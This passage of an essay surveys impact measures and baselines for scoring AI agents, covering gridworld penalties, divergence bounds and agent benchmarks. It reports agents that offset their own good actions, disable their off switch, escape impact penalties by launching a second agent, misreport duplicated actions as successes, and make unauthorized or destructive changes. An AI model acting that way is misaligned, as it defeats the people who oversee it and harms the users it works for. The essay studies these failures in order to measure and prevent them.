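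If we measure optimization against the starting state, the agent has no motive to grab the vase, but the score is wrong because an agent that sat idle during the sale would get credit for it. A company makes the same mistake when it compares December's sales with November's and attributes the whole increase to the agent it installed in between.

### Doing nothing since the start

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer buys the vase in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Researchers define "nothing" differently. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but always takes an empty action. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, in a 2017 paper on low-impact AI, use a world in which nobody switched the AI on. These two baselines can differ because an agent's presence can affect people. If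 the workers stop watching the belt when they see a robot beside it, the vase is safer in the world with no robot.

When no customer is waiting, the inaction baseline creates a different problem. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing. If the agent takes the vase off the belt, it collects a reward for saving it, but it is then penalized on every later step because the vase would have been broken under the baseline. It can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, which researchers call offsetting.

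Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, that offsetting can be more harmful after a long delay, because people may have made decisions based on the change. If the vase has spent two years in a museum, putting it back on the belt does more damage than it would have done on the first day.

Some offsetting is desirable, however. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by David Lindner and colleagues, discusses an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside, so we want it to undo its action by closing the door. Lindner and colleagues point out that the open door is a step on the way to the goal, while the safe vase on the belt is a consequence of achieving it. They suggest drawing a causal graph of the task and forbidding the agent to undo whatever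 follows from the goal. This requires a graph and a task with a clear end, and many tasks have no clear end.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent at every step while the task stays done. The agent would then lose more by putting the vase back than it would gain. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop it from doing so might also lead it to ignore real harm. An agent rewarded at every step also has a reason to resist being shut down.

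For measuring optimization, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing works much better than comparing it with the starting state. An agent that saves a vase from breaking gets credit for the intact vase, and an idle agent gets no credit for sales other people make. Offsetting, where the agent saves the vase and then puts it back to be broken, comes from penalizing the agent for its impact. An evaluator who only measures the run afterward gives the agent no reason to do this.

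### Doing nothing at this step only

Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the motive for offsetting. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at the current step only. The agent incurs the penalty once, as it takes the vase off the belt and collects the reward. On the next step the vase is safe whether or not the agent acts, so the agent has no penalty to avoid by putting it back.

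But comparing only the present state misses delayed effects. If the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the penalty is small. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for the breakage.

The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once from the state after the agent's action and once from the state after inaction, with the agent doing nothing more in either. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, weighting the state *k* steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a number slightly below one. Suppose the ability to have an intact vase is worth 1 until the vase breaks and 0 afterward. If the vase would break *k* steps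 after the agent puts it on the belt, the penalty is the sum of the weights from that step onward, which is γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.98 if the vase breaks after 2 steps and 0.37 if it breaks after 100.

These simulated futures are also flawed, because in them the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues compare this with judging a jump without letting the jumper prepare to land. In the shopping example, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because it never closes the door in the simulated future. Closing the door later doesn't remove the penalty, so the agent no longer has a reason to do so.

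The stepwise baseline also doesn't prevent offsetting that the agent arranges in advance. For example, a machine might, at the press of a button, lift the vase off the belt, trigger the reward and then put the vase back. The vase ends up broken whether or not the agent presses the button, so the penalty for pressing it is small.

A more serious problem is that doing nothing can be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing at any moment, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. The inaction baseline has the same problem when the agent takes over a car already moving. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but it applies only to driving, and nobody has a definition that covers every task. Experts could write a safe default for each task,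 though Lindner and colleagues note that this takes time and isn't always possible.

The crash causes a different problem for measuring optimization. Suppose that letting go of the wheel for any one second would cause a crash 99 times in 100. Avoiding the crash then scores 6.6 bits, and if the evaluator adds up the scores for every second, an uneventful hour of driving scores nearly 24,000 bits. A nervous beginner and an expert would both score about that much. The evaluator can avoid this by comparing the whole trip with the trip someone else would have driven, but that is no longer a stepwise baseline.

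Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise for impact penalties. The agent would choose a plan covering a fixed number of steps, and the baseline would be a world in which it did nothing from the start of that plan. The agent could then open the door and close it within one plan without being penalized for the vase. It could also save the vase and put it back within one plan, but it would have no incentive to undo anything from earlier plans.

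### What to compare with the baseline

Measuring distance from the baseline is also hard. Every action moves atoms that move other atoms, so after a while the world with the action differs from the world without it almost everywhere. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could affect the weather, delay a conception by seconds and so change who is born.

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by billions of features, coarse enough to ignore atoms but detailed enough to capture any important change. As Naiff and Goel describe the proposal, the features might include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. They describe one version of the impact score as the largest change in any single feature. Another version takes many utility functions and finds the largest difference that the AI's presence makes to the expected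 value of any of them.

Ignoring atoms isn't enough, because large objects can matter less than small ones. Armstrong later gave the example of an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by displaced mass.

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggested comparing probabilities instead of single worlds. The baseline is then a default distribution, like the one in Yudkowsky's measure. If an agent picks up the vase, the weather in three weeks will differ from the weather in the one simulated world where it didn't. But the chance of rain is about the same either way, so the divergence between the two distributions would be small. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no one who had built such a measure.

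Most concrete proposals instead measure what the agent could still do afterward. The reachability of a state *y* from a state *x*, written R(*x*; *y*), is the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y* by the best route. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. If γ is 1, reachability is the chance of ever getting there. The most obvious penalty is then 1 − R(current state; baseline state), which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. Its flaw is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred without raising the penalty.

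Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed *relative reachability*, which looks at every state *s* and asks how much harder it has become to reach:

(1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(current; *s*), 0)

In a world with three states, the vase is on the belt, off the belt, or broken. If an agent breaks a vase that would otherwise have stayed safe, it can no longer reach two of the three states, so its penalty is 2/3 when γ is 1.

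Under this formula, even a small penalty can cause offsetting. In the inaction baseline the vase is broken, but the agent has saved it. If γ is 1, the agent can still reach every state, so it receives no penalty. If γ is 0.99 and breaking the vase takes three steps, the broken state is slightly harder to reach than in the baseline, and the penalty is about 0.01 per step. The agent has already collected its reward and has no other incentive, so this penalty is enough to make it put the vase back.

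Relative reachability only partly fixes the problem of the hundred vases. Suppose each vase is either intact or broken and nothing else changes. The agent can reach half as many states after breaking one vase and a quarter as many after two, so the penalty for breaking *k* vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The penalty is 0.5 after the first vase and 0.999 after ten, so breaking the other ninety adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, which would help but would also bring human values into the measure.

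*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal *i*, Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is how much of it the agent could achieve if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty, as Naiff and Goel give it, is

Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 5 if the agent does nothing. Action A, a shortcut that knocks over the vase, earns a reward of 1 and leaves the goals worth 4 and 5. Action B, a detour, earns 0.8 and leaves them worth 10 and 4.

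| Action | Reward | Penalty | Score with penalty weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the shortcut | 1 | (6 + 0) / 15 = 0.40 | 0.60 |
| B, the detour | 0.8 | (0 + 1) / 15 = 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the detour. It would take the shortcut if the weight were below 0.6, and it would do nothing if the weight were above 12.

The absolute value bars in the formula mean that gains are penalized as much as losses. An action that raised the first goal from 10 to 16 would get the same 0.40 penalty as the shortcut, whereas relative reachability penalizes only losses. Penalizing gains discourages an agent from accumulating power, unless it can give the power to a second agent, but it also discourages the agent from making the world better.

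### What the gridworld experiments showed

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines by training simple agents in small grid worlds. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and each result is an average over 20 runs. Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used a box world, where the shortest path to the goal irreversibly pushes a box into a corner and a slightly longer path leaves it movable. The table shows how agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility behaved.

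| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the diner | Saves it | Takes the safe path |
| Inaction | Leaves it | Puts it back on the belt in most versions | Takes the safe path |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves it | Saves it | Takes the safe path |

In the vase world with the inaction baseline, four of the six versions of these penalties led the agent to put the vase back. The version of relative reachability that counts only losses, with γ equal to 1, avoided this, as expected from the three-state example. One version of attainable utility avoided it some of the time, probably because training hadn't settled. Agents with the plain unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner under every baseline. They left the sushi alone even under the starting-state baseline, but only because the starting state was unreachable whatever they did, so the penalty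 was always at its maximum.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the penalties caused the bad behavior in those two worlds. A penalty prevented damage only in the box world, where the agent with no penalty scored zero.

In a fourth world, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if they were penalized only for lost reachability or utility, but left it alone if they were also penalized for gains. Presumably this is because staying switched on increases what the agent can do. The results don't include the stepwise baseline, because the method for simulating futures didn't work in this world.

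These early experiments were proofs of concept run under favorable conditions. The agents could perfectly simulate what would happen if they did nothing. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best according to the designer's true preferences, which a real designer can't write down. Calculating reachability between every pair of states is impossible in any world much larger than a grid. Turner and colleagues later applied attainable utility preservation to more complex environments, but these were still simulations.

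### Can an impact measure do without human values?

Some AI safety researchers doubt that better baselines will be enough. They want an impact measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe, and leave the agent able to do useful work, but they expect any measure that meets the first two requirements to fail the third.

An example from Lindner and colleagues shows how this could happen. An AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with a plant that isn't running. A kilogram of oxygen adds as much to the penalty as a kilogram of poison, so the system may choose a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. The system shuts the plant down if the penalty is heavy and releases the poison if it is light. Listing the toxic chemicals would solve the problem, but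 the list would express human values.

In their review, Naiff and Goel reply by giving up full independence from values. They argue that people's judgments of impact are easier to learn than their values, partly because people agree about impact more. Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was a big change, though not on whether it was good. Where people disagree, the designer can treat an action as high-impact if anyone considers it so. Errors also matter less, since overestimating an action's impact only makes the agent too cautious. But treating more actions as high-impact makes the agent do less, so this approach addresses the worry about safety better than the worry about usefulness.

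Others argue that impact measures should be fully independent of human values. They see these measures as a backup in case attempts to teach an AI human values fail, and a backup that learns from the same data could fail for the same reasons. This is a reason to want a value-free measure, but it doesn't show that an agent constrained by one could still be useful.

Designers could also start with a penalty weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent becomes useful. In the example with the shortcut and the detour, any weight between 0.6 and 12 works. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the useful range may be very small, so a designer could go straight from a weight that stops the agent to one that allows harm. Naiff and Goel add that the designer may not notice this, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people don't.

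Some pessimists think even a perfect impact measure would achieve little. A competitor could reduce the penalty or leave it out. If AI systems change the world quickly in ways that people want, it is unclear what a small impact would mean, or how it would keep humans from gradually losing control. An impact measure helps most when people have already agreed to avoid drastic change and worry mainly about accidents.

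Much of this pessimism concerns penalties that control what an agent does. Lindner and colleagues mention using a high impact reading to prompt human feedback instead of to reduce the agent's reward. A crude measure is more tolerable there, since a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time and doesn't stop the plant. The measure still needs a baseline, and if the car always crashes in that baseline, the reading would not alert anyone to the spilled coffee.

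## Baselines for agents that use tools over long runs

Unlike the agents in the gridworld experiments, which could do little more than move around, agents built on language models can call programs that do most of a task. Their scores therefore depend on whether the baseline includes those programs.

Suppose a factory asks an agent to choose a machine's settings. The agent calls a solver, a program that searches for good settings, and finds settings that a random choice would match or beat one time in a million. Compared with a single random choice, the result scores 19.9 bits. Compared with 1,000 random guesses, it scores about 10 bits, because 1,000 guesses have roughly a one in 1,000 chance of doing as well. Compared with a reference policy, such as an earlier model that calls the same solver in half its runs, it scores one bit. The agent's effort is one tool call whichever baseline the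 evaluator picks.

The agent and the solver together achieved 19.9 bits, of which the agent added one by choosing to call the solver. The other 18.9 bits are due to the solver and to the reference policy's tendency to call it. If the reference policy always called the solver, the agent would score zero for producing the same well-tuned machine.

### Wealth, access and homemade tools

Robin Hanson raised a version of this problem in a 2008 comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*. He wrote that it was unclear what distinguished intelligence, as Yudkowsky defined it, from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter answered that wealth lets people outsource intelligence, for example by buying an iPhone designed by smart engineers instead of creating one themselves. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary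 domain, and he left the rest to his next essay, which brought in efficiency.

An agent that calls a solver is outsourcing, since the people who wrote the solver did the optimizing and the agent gets the benefit. The term fits access less well, because getting access may take no intelligence from anyone, as when a village idiot is told a bank password. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) makes a similar point about political power: if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. An evaluator who wants to credit the agent and not its position therefore has to give the reference policy the same tools, passwords and budget.

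Long runs complicate this because agents make tools as they go. Suppose the agent writes its own solver on the first day and uses it to choose a setting every morning for a month. If the baseline is a random choice, the thirty settings score 598 bits in total. If the baseline each morning includes everything already on the agent's disk, every setting after the first day scores about zero. The first total counts the same programming work thirty times, and the second leaves out most of the solver's benefit. An evaluator can credit the agent once for writing the solver and separately report how often the solver was useful.

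### Baselines an evaluator could use

The table shows five practical baselines applied to the solver example. The human figure is based on the assumption that one engineer in ten would think of using a solver.

| Baseline | Score for the solver run | What the evaluator needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Infinite, if the old setting was worse and nobody else would have changed it | A prediction of the world without the agent | The prediction gets worse as the run gets longer |
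| The same agent without tools | About 10 bits, with 1,000 guesses | Extra runs with the tools switched off | Many tasks become impossible |
| A reference policy with the same tools | 1 bit | An earlier model and many runs | Bad habits that both agents share score near zero |
| A typical human worker | 3.3 bits | People's time | Long tasks are slow and expensive to repeat |
| The changes the user authorized | None, since the change is either allowed or not | A list of permitted changes | It doesn't measure how hard or unlikely a result was |

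Research on impact measures has found faults in the no-action baseline. These faults get worse in a busy company, where the evaluator has to guess what dozens of colleagues would have done over several months.

Taking the tools away works well for measuring what a tool contributes, as Qin and Zhang did by counting the bits of hint that a search tool saves. But an agent without a booking system has no chance of booking a flight, so any agent that does book one gets an infinite score against this baseline.

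An evaluator can run a reference policy as often as needed in a copy of the environment. But the scores change whenever the evaluator changes the reference. The same agent might score ten bits against last year's model and one bit against this year's, so anyone tracking progress has to keep running an old reference.

Most of us informally compare agents with people. Yudkowsky observes that a human judge gives high probability to solutions that come easily to humans, even if a chimpanzee would find them very hard. He thought this was one reason people said in 2008 that AI had made no progress, since machines hadn't yet reached the solutions people find obvious. A human baseline also separates weak agents poorly. If nine people in ten would do at least as well, the result scores 0.15 bits, and all worse results score between 0 and 0.15. On long projects the human figure is itself an estimate,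 as METR's was for the NanoGPT speedrun.

### Small departures over many steps

With a reference policy, an evaluator can also compare two agents one step at a time and add up the results. At each point in the agent's run, the evaluator works out how likely each next action is under the agent's policy and under the reference policy, given everything that has happened so far. The divergence between the policies' whole trajectories is then

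D(agent's trajectories ‖ reference trajectories) = average over the agent's runs of Σ D(agent's next action ‖ reference's next action)

where the sum runs over the steps. This holds because the probability of a trajectory is a product. Some of its terms are the probabilities of actions, which depend on the policy, and the others are the probabilities of observations, which depend on the environment. If both policies face the same environment, the observation terms cancel when we divide one trajectory's probability under the agent by its probability under the reference. The logarithm turns what remains into a sum.

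The divergence between the two policies' outcomes can't exceed this total, because merging trajectories that lead to the same outcome can reduce the difference between the policies but can't increase it.

A small departure from the reference policy at every step can allow a large change by the end of a run. Suppose the reference policy brings about some event in one run in a million. Making that event certain takes 19.9 bits of divergence over the whole run. A divergence of 0.05 bits per step adds up to 20 bits over 400 steps, which is enough.

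| Steps at 0.05 bits each | Total divergence (bits) | Highest possible chance of the one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 13% |
| 100 | 5 | 29% |
| 200 | 10 | 55% |
| 400 | 20 | 100% |

A divergence of 0.05 bits is hard to notice in a single action. Suppose an agent splits 400 orders between two equally good suppliers, A and B. The reference policy picks each supplier half the time, while the agent picks A 63% of the time, a divergence of just under 0.05 bits per order. Over the whole run, though, A gets at least 248 orders in about 68% of the agent's runs and in only about one in a million of the reference policy's. The agent could guarantee at least 248 with about the same total divergence by keeping count and favoring A more whenever A fell behind.

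The bound is informative when the total is small compared with how unlikely the event is. After 40 steps, the evaluator can be sure that the agent won't usually cause the one-in-a-million event, but after 400 the bound rules out nothing. A large total can also build up without anything unusual happening. If a new model opens every message with a phrase that the reference model uses one time in four, that adds two bits per step, or 800 bits over 400 steps, though the phrase may change nothing. An evaluator can reduce the total by comparing only the tool calls.

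Random events in the environment don't invalidate the bound as long as they are equally likely for both policies, but they make it looser, because an agent's choices may hardly affect an outcome that depends mostly on the weather or the stock market. The bound fails if the environment has changed between the reference runs and the agent's runs. If the reference runs date from March and the agent's from September, a website may have a new layout and prices may have risen. The observation terms then no longer cancel, and the evaluator would need to know the environment's probabilities to correct for the difference.

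If the reference policy has no solver, it calls one with probability zero, so an agent that calls one has infinite divergence and the bound is useless. Giving the reference policy the solver makes the divergence finite. If the reference policy then calls it in half its runs, always calling it adds only one bit of divergence, but the agent gets a setting 19.9 bits better than a random choice. A cap on divergence from a capable reference policy, used as a safeguard, can therefore still allow very large effects on the world.

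### When to judge the outcome

A run's measured outcome can depend on when the evaluator checks it. A tidy room may score 11 bits on Monday but only one bit on Friday if, without the agent, a cleaner would have come by then in half of all weeks. Harm can also take time to appear, as when an email the agent sends offends a customer and loses the company a contract two months later.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The tasks required every action to happen exactly once, and Li made some of the agents' requests fail in realistic ways. For example, when a request to charge a customer times out, the agent can't tell whether the request was lost or only the reply.

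Leading models repeated an action in 0.5% of episodes when they could check at once whether it had gone through, but in 56% when the original request was still on its way. In the second case, the agent looked for the charge, didn't find it and sent another, and then the original arrived. Li proves that no amount of checking lets an agent always finish the job without ever repeating the action, unless it knows the longest possible delay. Until a late request arrives, everything the agent sees is the same as if the request had been lost, so an agent that eventually resends every lost request will also resend one that is only very late.

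In one version of the test, late requests arrived between 40 seconds and two hours after the agent sent them. An evaluator who checked the customer's account as soon as the agent stopped could find one charge when a second was still to come. Li therefore scores each episode only after all pending requests have arrived. The agents' own reports could not replace this check, because agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action.

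Tool design also made a large difference. Some services accept an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and ignore it. When Li offered keys for every action, the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. An evaluator who compared the two results without knowing about the keys would wrongly conclude that the agents had become more careful.

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat harm that the agent repairs. Li counts a double charge even if the agent later refunds it. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal that cancels the penalty once the harm is repaired. At each step, the agent gets a penalty for any increase in its distance from the baseline and an equivalent reward for any decrease, so the total depends only on the final state, apart from time discounting. This works well for an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and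 closes it again, but it misses the harm if a double charge leaves the customer unable to pay rent before the refund arrives. Counting every effect would include that harm, but it would also penalize the agent for opening the door.

### Calls that can't be undone

A simpler test is whether anyone can undo an action at all. Evaluators can often answer this without predicting what would have happened otherwise. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels:

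- *Pure* tools only calculate, such as one that turns "next Friday" into a date.
- *Read* tools look at data without changing it.
- *Write* tools make changes that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
- *Destructive* tools make changes that nobody can take back, such as deleting an event or paying for an order.

Sending an email is classed as destructive because the recipients will have read it, even though it only adds a message to a mailbox. A separate label records whether calling a tool twice has the same effect as calling it once.

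With these labels, a program can check a run without human or AI judges. The run passes if the user confirmed every destructive call beforehand, the agent never repeated an action that shouldn't happen twice, and it read the relevant data before changing it. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, made 94 deletions and sends without confirmation on one test set. Further training raised its success rate on that kind of task from 53% to 99%. The habit of asking first carried over only partly to an online shop whose tools the model hadn't seen in training. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that a model can attach the habit to particular tool names, so they also tried writing the labels into the tool descriptions. That helped only a little on unfamiliar tools.

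Similar labels already exist outside the laboratory. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets providers mark their tools as read-only or destructive, but these labels are only advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 census of 98,291 tools that found such labels were common but too coarse to describe what a call does.

Even good tool labels can't fully capture harm, because harm depends on the particular call. Deleting a temporary file gets the same label as deleting the only copy of some credentials. Sending one email gets the same label as sending ten thousand, much as the simplest reachability penalty was no higher for a hundred broken vases than for one. Correctable steps can also add up to a permanent change. An agent might move a backup to the trash and then set the trash to empty itself every night. Someone could reverse either step that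 afternoon, but by the next morning the backup is gone. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists "irreversible tool chains" among the ways agents fail.

### How finely to describe the result

Any measure based on probabilities needs a list of possible outcomes, and a list with too much detail makes every outcome look improbable. Suppose an evaluator records the moment an agent finishes, to the millisecond. If the agent is equally likely to finish at any time within an hour, each exact moment has a probability of about one in 3.6 million, so the outcome of every run is about 21.8 bits improbable.

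Yudkowsky's measure avoids this if the ranking ignores the clock, since outcomes that differ only in finishing time then tie. Divergence doesn't use a ranking, so finishing times still affect it. If the agent always finishes ten minutes before the reference policy could, the two never produce the same timestamp, and their divergence is infinite even if they did identical work.

Recording too little detail hides harm, as with the coding agents that deleted a backup while tidying a folder. A reasonable middle course is to record changes instead of whole states. SABench, the benchmark in *Task Success Is Not Enough*, records five facts about each successful change: the tool, the action, the item, the fields that changed, and whether the change reached anyone outside the workspace. It leaves out failed calls, calls that change nothing, and reads, so an agent that opened every message in a colleague's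 mailbox would leave no trace in the record.

The list can include features that don't matter in themselves. Naiff and Goel point out that we would consider the moon's disappearance a huge impact even if we didn't care about the moon, because so many other things would change. For an agent, the number of database rows it altered might be such a feature, since a jump from ten to a thousand usually means that something important has changed.

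Long runs also cause problems because the agent's knowledge changes. Naiff and Goel warn that if an impact penalty relies on the agent's own predictions, the agent has an incentive to change them to make its impact look small. They also warn that a description of impact that matched people's judgment at the start may stop matching it as the agent learns more. An evaluator who measures from outside avoids the first problem but still has to update the list when the agent starts doing new kinds of work.

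### Agents that build other agents

Naiff and Goel summarize Stuart Armstrong's 2020 argument that an agent can escape some impact penalties by building a second agent. Attainable utility and relative reachability measure what the agent itself could do after an action, so they don't directly measure what a second agent could do.

Under a stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty on gains in ability, a purchasing agent would be penalized for giving itself control of the whole budget, because it could then achieve more of its auxiliary goals. If it instead started a separate program that controlled the budget and didn't take orders from the agent, the agent's own abilities would hardly change, so the penalty for starting the program would be small. At every later step, the program would keep spending whether the agent acted or did nothing. The two worlds being compared would be nearly the same,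 so the penalty for the program's spending would be close to zero.

The trick works only if the agent doesn't control the second agent once the second agent starts to act. Otherwise the second agent's actions would count as the first agent's. The second agent must also be limited enough that creating it doesn't trigger the penalty, though Naiff and Goel report that this limit is loose. The trick indirectly defeats penalties that count only losses of ability, because an agent that has gained power this way can do drastic things and still be able to reach its other goals. The agent could also persuade a person to act for it instead of building a second agent.

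Agents that use tools can do something similar without intending to evade a penalty, for example by scheduling a script or starting a helper. An evaluator who compares the whole run with a world in which the agent never started will count the script's effects, because that world has no script. An evaluator who tracks features of the world, such as account balances, will also count them, regardless of who changed those features.

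Adding up divergence step by step shows how far the agent departs from the reference policy only if the evaluator describes the agent's actions in enough detail. Suppose the reference policy starts a helper in half its runs, always to format documents, and the agent always starts one to move money. If the evaluator records both actions as "started a helper," the divergence is one bit, and the resulting bound wrongly implies that the reference policy would often have moved the money too. The evaluator has to include the helper's instructions in the description of the action, or treat the helper's actions as the agent's own.

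### The user's permission as a baseline

SABench compares an agent's changes with what the user allowed, rather than with what would have happened otherwise. Each task has a list of permitted changes. After the run, a program flags every change not on the list, apart from bookkeeping such as marking an email as read after answering it. A separate check replays the changes on the original data to see whether they achieved the user's goal. Neither check uses a person or language model as a judge.

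In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about a technical fault. The list permits one reply to the client. Four of the eleven models also commented on a linked support ticket in the company's system. These models met the goal but made an unauthorized change.

The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that met the goal. The second figure overstates how often an agent finishes a task and also makes unauthorized changes, because 192 of the 252 runs behind it came from ambiguous tasks, whose goals SABench counts as met whatever the agent does.

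| Model | Met the goal | Made an unauthorized change | Acted without asking on ambiguous tasks | Made an unauthorized change visible outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 48.9% | 12.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6% | 18.4% | 37.8% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% | 33.3% | 6.0% |
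| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% | 37.8% | 6.5% |
| GLM-5 | 89.0% | 11.9% | 28.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal almost equally often, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes more than three times as often. The rate of unauthorized changes also varied by task. Models acted without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous requests, despite instructions to ask instead of guessing. The rate was 11.0% on tasks that tempted them to do something extra, 7.8% on tasks with look-alike items, and 6.5% on tasks where a permitted change could set off others, such as notices to outside guests. It was about twice as high when the item belonged to a series or had related records in another tool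 as when it stood alone.

Measuring improbability would miss much of this. If the reference policy were a random pick from the eleven models, it would comment on the linked ticket four times in eleven, so a comment would be only 1.5 bits improbable. Qwen 3.5 Plus guesses on ambiguous tasks 60% of the time, so a guess is unsurprising compared with its own usual behavior. Judging by permission can identify a fault that every model shares, because permission doesn't depend on how common a behavior is. Conversely, the solver's setting is 19.9 bits better than a random choice, but if the factory asked for a new setting, the agent did exactly what it had permission to do.

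In some ways, permission also measures less than improbability does. SABench records whether a change was authorized and whether outsiders could see it, but not how much harm it did, so a stray comment counts as much as canceling a whole series of meetings. An authorized change can also do serious harm, for example if the user approves deleting a folder without knowing what is in it.

The result depends on which changes the list allows. If SABench allowed extra changes to items the agent already had permission to change, the overall rate would fall from 15.2% to 13.3%. If it counted only changes visible outside the workspace, the rate would be 7.6%. The ranking of the models would stay broadly similar in both cases. Three people who didn't know the benchmark's verdicts also judged 106 possible changes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and their majority matched the benchmark's verdict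 on 72 of those. In the other six, the benchmark had flagged a change that most of them would have allowed. The remaining 28 had no clear majority, so even people are often unsure what a user has authorized.

An agent could avoid all unauthorized changes by always asking before it acts, so SABench also counts unnecessary questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorized changes least often but asked unnecessary questions most often, on 17.3% of unambiguous tasks. In a further test on 115 tasks, three models received an instruction to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. Unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the models met the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often.

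SABench runs stop after 16 steps, and each model tried each task only once. Each task permits only a few changes, so the benchmark's designers can list them all in advance. Nobody could do that for a coding agent that works for two weeks. The SABench paper suggests that permissions for coding agents would have to cover particular files and folders instead of single changes. Such permissions are easier to write down, but they also allow any bad edit within those files.

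## Which measure gives better warning of harm

A high reading on a measure of optimization often has little to do with harm, though an evaluator might hope to use it as a warning when nobody can list in advance which changes an agent is permitted to make.

Suppose an agent deletes a company's production database by mistake, using one command and perhaps fifty tokens. As in the Replit incident, the deletion scores about zero bits. If the evaluator ignores the ranking and measures only how unusual the deletion is, the score may still be modest. For example, it is 7.6 bits if a reference policy makes the same mistake in one run in 200. Now suppose another agent beats a strong chess program in 40 moves, and at each turn only one legal move in eight keeps the win within reach. A player moving at random would manage this about once in 2¹²⁰ games, so this harmless win scores about 120 bits.

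An asteroid strike changes the world enormously without optimizing anything. A commenter under *how to measure optimisation power* suggested that an asteroid is dangerous because it could greatly increase disorder on Earth, while a powerful optimizer is dangerous because it could greatly decrease it. Another commenter replied that an optimizer might be trying to increase disorder, so the direction of the change doesn't distinguish the two.

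Armstrong made a related point when he opened that discussion, writing that an AI is "not one to fear" if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. One reply was that the problem leaves little room for improvement. For example, if half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, a single bit of optimization reaches 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. Bits measure how rare a result is, so we still have to judge separately how much it matters.

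High scores deserve some suspicion, because an agent may reach a very high rank in ways the ranking doesn't account for. An agent told only to make money on the stock market, for instance, has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

### Sampling from the top of a baseline

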